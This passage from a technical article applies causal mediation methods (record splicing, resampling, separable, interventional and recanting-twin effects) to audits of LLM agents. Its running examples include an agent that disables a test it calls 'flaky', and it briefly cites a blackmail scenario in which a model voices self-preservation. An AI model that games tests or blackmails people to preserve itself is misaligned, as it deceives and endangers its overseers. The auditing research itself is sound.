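On average, the models succeeded about 14 percentage points less often when the record and the database disagreed. In tasks where the change added a new entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. The two messages differed in content as well as truth, since only the failure message stated that no data had changed, and this could explain part of the result. GPT-5.5 did worse even when the steps that didn't match the database were its own, so the effect isn't just a reaction to another model's work.

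In a separate test, agents had to fill a grid with correct values. After an agent entered a wrong value, the researchers changed its record to show the right one but left the grid unchanged. Of the next few values, the share that were correct at the end fell from 50% to 44%, even though the rewritten record contained one of the answers. Giving the same answer in a truthful note raised the share to 66%, compared with 51% for a neutral note.

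Restoring a snapshot of the environment prevents a splice from creating conflicts between the record and its surroundings. But an experimenter shouldn't discard every conflicting record, because agents also produce such records without a splice. In the runs that supplied material for the grid test, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times, and in 393 of those cases the grid held a wrong value that the record listed as successfully set. Positivity depends on whether the agent could have produced the record in that situation, whether or not the record is true.

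### Remedies

One remedy is to use only records that are plausible in both contexts. The simplest version excludes records that mention the item, but this changes which runs the result describes. Suppose 80% of the agent's "flaky" entries cite the note when it is present. Runs with these citations make up 56% of all runs with the note. Only about a third of the remaining runs contain a "flaky" entry, compared with 70% overall. If the auditor splices only records from the remaining runs into contexts without the note, the agent disables the test 14.1% of the time. The estimated pure indirect effect is then 0.083 instead of 0.228. This estimate is correct for runs that don't cite the note, but it leaves out most of the runs in which the note changed the agent's steps.

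Researchers can also describe the steps more coarsely, so that the same description applies under both conditions. To study how a candidate's name affected Qwen3-8B's decisions about job interviews, Macar and colleagues grouped the sentences in its reasoning by meaning. A remark that someone is overqualified, for example, can appear whatever the candidate's name. On average, the presence or absence of these types of sentence accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between names suggesting a Black woman and names suggesting a white man, although the mediation was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. That share comes from a regression, so it is valid only if no other feature of the reasoning influences both the sentences and the decision. Any influence of the name through features outside the groups counts as direct.

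Resampling makes the steps fit the context they are placed in. At the point where the agent would write its "flaky" entry, the auditor can have it generate candidates without the note and keep one that calls the test flaky. This takes ten attempts on average, because the agent writes such an entry 10% of the time without the note. The mediator is then the idea that the test is flaky, however the agent words it, so the result excludes any influence the note had through the exact wording. If the agent never calls the test flaky without the note, the auditor can't construct the record, and positivity fails.

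Resampling can also keep an idea out of the steps. If the experimenter deletes a sentence only once, the model may repeat its content later, so Macar and colleagues resampled until the content stopped reappearing. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly affected the decision. Sentences that formed a plan had more influence. This procedure shows what the agent does when it can't express an idea, but not what it would have done without the item, because the item's other effects remain in the steps.

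Replacing the item with neutral text can make the context look more normal, but the replacement may have its own effect. Pakhomov and colleagues found no clear effect of a neutral note in the grid task, but in AppWorld a similar note raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 6.7 percentage points.

Auditors can leave the question unchanged and report how much the two sets of records overlap. They can count the records that cite the item and, with an open-weight model, calculate how likely each record is in both contexts and how many are impossible under truncated sampling. They can then give a range that assumes nothing about the unsupported records. If auditors don't trust the result for the 56% of runs that cite the note, the rate at which those runs disable the test could be anything from 0 to 1. E[Y(0, M(1))] then lies between 0.062 and 0.622, and the pure indirect effect between 0.004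 and 0.564. If the steps written without the note are all plausible when the note is in the context, auditors can still report the pure direct and total indirect effects without such a range.

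## Direct and indirect effects defined by experiments that can be run

Some researchers avoid Y(1, M(0)) and define direct and indirect effects through experiments that can be run. The experimenter changes the item, the steps or both, and compares the resulting runs, so the definitions don't depend on what a single run would do under two incompatible conditions.

### Splitting the item into two copies

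To explain why natural direct effects matter, Pearl often describes changing the treatment without intervening on the mediator. Robins and colleagues use such changes to define direct and indirect effects, with cigarettes as the example. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins cause them without affecting blood pressure. The natural direct effect of smoking is then the effect of smoking nicotine-free cigarettes. Once nicotine-free cigarettes exist, a four-arm trial can expose people to both components, either one alone, or neither. Researchers call effects defined this way separable effects.

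For an agent, the two components can be two copies of the same item, one visible while the agent writes its steps and the other visible when it acts. The software assembles a prompt for every call to the model, so it can show or hide the item each time. The flaky-test example gives these results:

| Note visible while the agent writes its steps | Note visible when the agent acts | Share of runs that disable the test |
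|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.058 |
| No | Yes | 0.170 |
| Yes | No | 0.286 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.590 |

The mediation formula gave the same four numbers, and so the same direct and indirect effects, but here each number is the outcome of a group of runs.

An operator might deploy an agent that works like the one in either mixed arm. Software that shows a note only before the final decision creates the condition in the second row, and software that drops old notes during compaction creates the condition in the third. The operator can use these results without taking a view on natural effects.

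To keep the note in the same position, the experimenter can reserve a place in the context and switch its content between the note and neutral text. The experimenter must also change the project file, in case the agent reopens it. Two more groups of ordinary runs, with and without the note, can show whether splitting the runs changes the agent's behaviour. If it doesn't, the group with the note should match the last row and the group without it the first. Robins and colleagues mention a six-arm trial of this kind by Mats Stensrud and co-workers. Some hosted models reject or drop reasoning when earlier messages change, so the experiment is easiest with an open-weight model. In the third row, the steps may also refer to a note that is no longer in the context, which raises the problem of implausible records.

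### When the trial gives the natural effect

The second row equals the average of Y(1, M(0)) if two isolation conditions hold in every run:

- The copy shown at the action does not affect the steps.
- The copy shown during the steps affects the action only through those steps.

The first condition holds for an agent because of timing, provided the agent has no information beforehand that a note is coming. Robins and colleagues give a similar warning about their river blindness example, where villagers must decide whether to take ivermectin before they learn that a clinic is available. The second condition holds if the steps include everything that carries over to the action. It can fail if the software reuses cached numbers computed with the note in the context, or if the agent has changed a file that is missing from the record.

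Under these conditions, the outcome of each run in the second arm equals Y(1, M(0)), so the averages are equal even if cross-world independence is false. In the stock example, every order in this arm would succeed, which is the correct answer. The experimenter doesn't need a snapshot, because each run stays in its own environment.

The trial would also give the right answer of 10% for the program that swaps its two random numbers, as long as the program keeps its original numbers to the end.

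The natural effect still depends on an assumption that no experiment can fully test. An experimenter can check whether the copy shown at the action changes the distribution of steps, and whether the earlier copy changes the outcome among runs with the same steps and the same copy at the action. But these checks compare groups of runs, and opposite violations in different runs could cancel out. The agent's code can supply much of the missing evidence, since it determines what the model reads at each point.

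The trial can also test the mediation formula, which uses the two ordinary arms to predict the two mixed ones. If the second arm's result were 0.25 instead of the predicted 0.17, the formula would be wrong for this split of the note. The cause could be a hidden factor that links the steps and the action, or a lack of isolation between the two copies.

If isolation fails, the trial still gives a correct result for the modified agent, but that result is no longer the natural effect for the ordinary agent. For example, if the experimenter adds the note at the end of the context and the agent gives it more weight than a note it read forty tool calls ago, the trial measures the effect of a late message. In medicine, Nabi and Benkeser find such splits most credible in carefully engineered settings, such as vaccine trials that separate the ingredients that produce immunity from those that produce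 side effects.

An experimenter can also split an item by content. In the stock example, one component would be the instruction to use the catalogue, and the other would be the permission to submit orders. This version of the trial shows which sentence the company should delete. The effect it measures would equal the natural effect only if the permission didn't change how the agent checked the stock.

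### Hiding the item from one tool call

When the mediator is a single tool call, the experimenter can show or hide the note at three points: when the agent writes its plan, when it makes the call and when it acts. To isolate the note's own influence on the call, the experimenter compares runs that have the note throughout with runs that lose it only during the call. The average in the second group is

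E[Y(1, L(1), M(0, L(1)))]

Here L is the plan and M is the tool call. This is the narrower effect discussed earlier, except that the agent now writes the shared plan with the note in its context. Both effects have the same values in the library example, and neither needs coupling.

Three switches give eight possible arms, and Robins and colleagues note that an eight-arm trial could test this kind of three-way split. No arm contains two plans from the same run, so none gives the natural indirect effect through the tool call alone. Hiding the note during both the plan and the call would make them a joint mediator.

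A medical example shows why someone might prefer the narrower quantity. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether adequate prenatal care prevents preterm birth by reducing pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. Earlier analyses had found that care raised the risk of preterm birth through pre-eclampsia. One possible explanation is that care also leads some women to stop smoking, and withdrawal may briefly worsen pre-eclampsia. The natural indirect effect combines this route with any reduction in pre-eclampsia that care produces without changing smoking. To separate the two, the paper holds smoking at the level it would have with care and changes only care's own influence on pre-eclampsia.

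Their analysis of birth records still needs a cross-world assumption, because nobody can withdraw prenatal care only while pre-eclampsia develops. An agent experiment can make the equivalent withdrawal, but the indirect effect again excludes influence through the plan.

### Drawing the steps from a pool of runs

Interventional effects keep the item whole but replace the steps. The experimenter records the mediator in many runs with the item and many without, which gives two pools. New runs, with or without the item, then receive a random draw from one of the pools. If G(a) is a draw from the pool for condition a, the effects are

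direct effect = E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))]

indirect effect = E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]

The draw has the same distribution as M(a) but is unrelated to the run that receives it. According to *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019), interventional effects are therefore defined for groups with the same background characteristics, while natural effects are defined for each individual. For an agent, such a group could be all runs that start from the same context.

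If the mediator is the complete record and the sampler draws fresh noise for each token, shuffling records among runs with the same starting context does not change the averages, so the flaky-test results stay the same.

Shuffling matters when the mediator is only part of the record. In the library example, the agent plans to use each library in half of its runs, and an unmodified agent always submits its work. If the experimenter replaces the agent's tool call with one drawn from a pool, the installed library matches the plan only half the time, so the agent submits in only half the runs in every arm. Both interventional effects are zero, even though the procedure has halved the submission rate they were meant to explain.

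Now suppose the agent plans to use library 1 in 80% of runs with the note and 20% without it.

| | Tool call from a run without the note | Tool call from a run with the note |
|---|---|---|
| New run without the note | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| New run with the note | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The interventional direct effect is 0.32 − 0.68 = −0.36, and the interventional indirect effect is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. Both values lie outside the possible ranges of the natural effects. The natural direct effect is between −1 and −0.6, and the natural indirect effect is between 0.6 and 1. The natural effects start from an agent that always submits, while the interventional effects start from a shuffled agent that submits 68% of the time.

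The two interventional effects add up to the item's total effect on the shuffled agent, which may differ from its total effect on the unmodified agent. If the agent always chose library 1 without the note and chose each library half the time with it, the note would have no total effect on the unmodified agent, which would always submit either way. The shuffled agent would always submit without the note but only half the time with it, so the interventional effects would add up to −0.5.

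Nabi and Benkeser doubt that anyone would carry out such random schemes in medicine, but the schemes may be realistic in software. For example, a company might save tool results in a shared cache and serve them to later runs, or give one session's notes to another. In those cases, an interventional effect describes what the company would see.

### An indirect effect that no run has

Miles argues that an indirect effect should be zero if changing the mediator from M(0) to M(1) would not change any individual's outcome. He calls this the sharp null criterion. Natural indirect effects meet it, but interventional ones may not.

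Suppose a note asks a coding agent to run the full test suite. In half of its runs, the agent plans to rely on the tests. It runs them with or without the note and submits its work only if it has run them. In the other half, it plans to rely on reading the code. It then runs the tests only if it has the note, but submits its work either way. The note has no indirect effect on submission in any run, because it changes whether the agent runs the tests only when the agent would submit regardless.

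Every run in the pool generated with the note includes the tests, but only half of the runs in the pool generated without it do. If the new runs have the note and receive tool calls from the first pool, they all submit. If they receive calls from the second pool, half of the runs that rely on tests don't get them, so 25% of all new runs fail to submit. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 0.25.

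The plan in this example doesn't depend on the note, so drawing each tool call from a run with the same kind of plan would solve the problem. In Miles's own construction, the treatment also changes the early variable, and the interventional effect can come arbitrarily close to 0.25 or −0.25 even though no individual has an indirect effect. Drawing the mediator only from individuals with the same value of the early variable widens these limits to 0.5 and −0.5.

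Tyler VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen had anticipated this objection, writing that such a result would occur only in "extremely unusual settings", because the treatment would have to affect the mediator in one set of people and the mediator would have to affect the outcome in a completely different set. Miles replies that anyone who relies on this must add it as an assumption. Even then, the interventional effect can have the wrong sign. He gives a case where it is negative although just under a quarter of individuals have a positive indirect effect and nobody has a negative one.

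For agents, a complete lack of overlap is probably unusual, but partial separation may be common. A plan often determines both which tools the agent uses and which results it takes into account, so an item may change many tool calls that have little effect on the action.

Miles also shows that the criterion holds under certain conditions, for example if the item and the mediator don't interact on average, or if the separable-effects model is correct. But under most of these conditions researchers can also estimate the natural indirect effect, so the interventional version has little advantage.

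Another reply is that interventional effects are useful even if they don't measure mediation. In research on health disparities, they can measure how much a gap would shrink if a disadvantaged group had the same distribution of some intermediate factor as an advantaged group. Miles accepts this use but objects to treating the result as evidence of a mechanism. In his own work on HIV treatment in Nigeria, the estimated effect of one drug regimen rather than another on treatment failure, through patients' adherence, was 0.0014 and not statistically significant. He writes that even if that figure were known to be exact, it wouldn't show that adherence mediated the effect for even one patient, because it is an interventional effect.

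### Recanting twins

Díaz (2022), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, responds to Miles by changing what passes along an arrow in the diagram instead of changing the variable itself. He compares this to audit studies of discrimination, in which researchers send employers similar résumés under different names, changing the information the employer receives but not any applicant's race. Editing an agent's context is much the same, since the experimenter can control what the model reads at each decision.

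This work led to recanting twins. For a recanting witness such as the plan in the library example, the twin is a second plan drawn at random from other runs under the chosen condition. The experimenter can use the run's own plan for one route and the twin for the other, without having to know which two plans belong to the same run.

The table applies this to the library example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The last column gives the natural effect along each route. For two of the routes, this effect depends on the coupling.

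| Route | What changes between the two sets of runs | Twin effect | Possible natural effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note → action | The note at the action | 0 | 0 |
| Note → plan → action | The plan read at the action, while the tool call follows a separate plan written with the note | 0.36 | 0.6 to 1 |
| Note → plan → tool call → action | The plan behind the tool call, while the agent reads a separate plan written without the note when it acts | −0.36 | −1 to −0.6 |
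| Note → tool call → action | The note at the tool call, with one shared plan | 0 | 0 |

Díaz proves that measures of this kind are zero along any route that carries no influence for any individual. In the test-suite example, all four twin effects are zero, while the interventional indirect effect is 0.25. In the library example, the twin effects also show that the note has no influence of its own on the action or the tool call. The interventional method gives only two combined figures, a direct effect of −0.36 and an indirect effect of 0.36.

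The four twin effects don't always add up to the total effect. The difference is a fifth term that belongs to no single route. *General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis* (2024), which extends twins to treatments that aren't just on or off, describes this term as a measure of intermediate confounding, meaning confounding by a variable that the treatment affects. The term is zero if there is no such variable, but it can also be zero when there is one. In the library example, the note changes the plan and the plan affects both the tool call and the action, yet the term is zero.

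*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, July 2026) compares twin effects with natural ones. The two are equal if the outcome follows a linear model in which the early variable and the mediator don't interact. They have the same sign if the influence along a route never goes in opposite directions for different individuals. Without such conditions, they can differ.

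Le and colleagues simulated four scenarios with 320 combinations of settings. The relationships were nonlinear, and individual effects could go in opposite directions. Twin and natural effects had different signs in 5% to 43% of cases. The ranking of the routes differed in 15% to 56%, which matters to an auditor deciding which route to block first. The disagreement depended strongly on the correlation between the early variable's values with and without the treatment. For an agent, this correlation is the coupling between plans, which no experiment on its behaviour reveals. An auditor can use twins to calculate an effect without knowing the coupling, but how closely that effect matches the natural one still depends on the coupling.

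For yes-or-no outcomes, the same analysis lets researchers use data to calculate limits on the gap between the natural and twin effects. In the library example, the upper limit for the route from the note through the plan to the action is 0.64. The gap would be that large if the plans with and without the note always differed, since the natural effect would then be 1 and the twin effect 0.36. The analysis also gives a lower limit on the combined gap for the two routes through the plan. In this example, that limit is zero because the errors on the two routes cancel out, even though each error is at least 0.24 in size.

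Twins also require more work than the other designs. A full analysis of the library example needs seven kinds of run, three of which combine a plan with a tool call that followed a different plan. Many of these combinations would never occur in an ordinary run.

### Single-world mixtures

In September 2026, Nabi and Benkeser proposed another approach, which keeps the natural effects. It makes Y(a, M(a′)) an ordinary single-world quantity by using a susceptibility marker, a characteristic that is fixed before treatment and determines whether the mediator occurs.

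In one of their examples, the treatment is a vaccine, the mediator is infection and the outcome is a rare adverse event such as inflammation of the heart. Suppose that people without the marker never become infected, vaccinated or not, and that people with it always become infected if unvaccinated. Researchers can then read everyone's M(0) from the marker. To find the average of Y(1, M(0)), they could vaccinate everyone, set infection to match each person's marker and average the outcomes. The result is a mixture of two controlled averages, one for each marker group, and finding it doesn't require cross-world independence.

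These assumptions also restrict the treatment's effect on the mediator. In the example, vaccination can prevent infection but never cause it. The equivalent assumption for the flaky-test note, that it can stop the agent from writing "flaky" but never lead it to do so, is false because the note raises the rate from 0.1 to 0.7. This version therefore can't be used to find E[Y(1, M(0))], the average needed to calculate the pure direct effect.

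A second version assumes that runs with the marker always write "flaky" when the note is present, and that runs without it never do, with or without the note. The marker then equals M(1), and the average it supplies is

E[Y(0, M(1))] = 0.7 × E[Y(0, 1) | marker] + 0.3 × E[Y(0, 0) | no marker]

This fits the observed rates. If the marker had no other connection with the action, the two averages on the right would be 0.40 and 0.02, and the result would again be 0.286. If it did have another connection, an experimenter who could observe the marker could measure the two averages directly.

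For an agent, the marker would have to be something fixed before the note arrives, such as the starting context and the saved state of the random number generator. That state might determine what the agent writes when it has the note. But runs without the marker must also never write "flaky" when the note is absent, and this depends on how the sampler pairs the two conditions, so this marker would bring back the coupling problem.

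If researchers can observe a marker, they can test some of these requirements by looking for runs that violate them. Without an observable marker, the mixture still explains what the natural effect means but doesn't by itself provide an estimate. Nabi and Benkeser don't claim that their assumptions are plausible in most settings.

### Choosing a design

| Question asked | Quantity | Runs needed | Assumption left |
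|---|---|---|---|
| What would the agent do if it saw the item only while writing its steps, or only when acting? | Separable effects | Four arms, plus ordinary runs as a check | None for the modified agent; isolation in every run if the result is to equal the natural effect |
| How much does the item itself change the action through one tool call, given the same plan? | Separable effect with a shared plan | Runs with the item throughout, and runs that hide it only during the call | Isolation of the copy shown during the call; influence through the plan is left out |
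| What would happen if agents received steps from other runs, with or without the item? | Interventional effects | Two pools of recorded steps, and four arms that receive random draws | None for the shuffled agent; further conditions, such as no interaction, for a claim about mediation |
| Does the item have any influence along a particular route? | Recanting-twin effects | Seven kinds of run, three of which combine a plan with a tool call based on another plan | Independent errors; similarity to the natural effects also depends on the coupling |
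| Can groups that were fixed before the item arrived reveal the natural effect? | Single-world mixture | Runs with the marker recorded and both the item and the steps set | A marker that fully determines the steps under one condition, and an item that changes them in only one direction |
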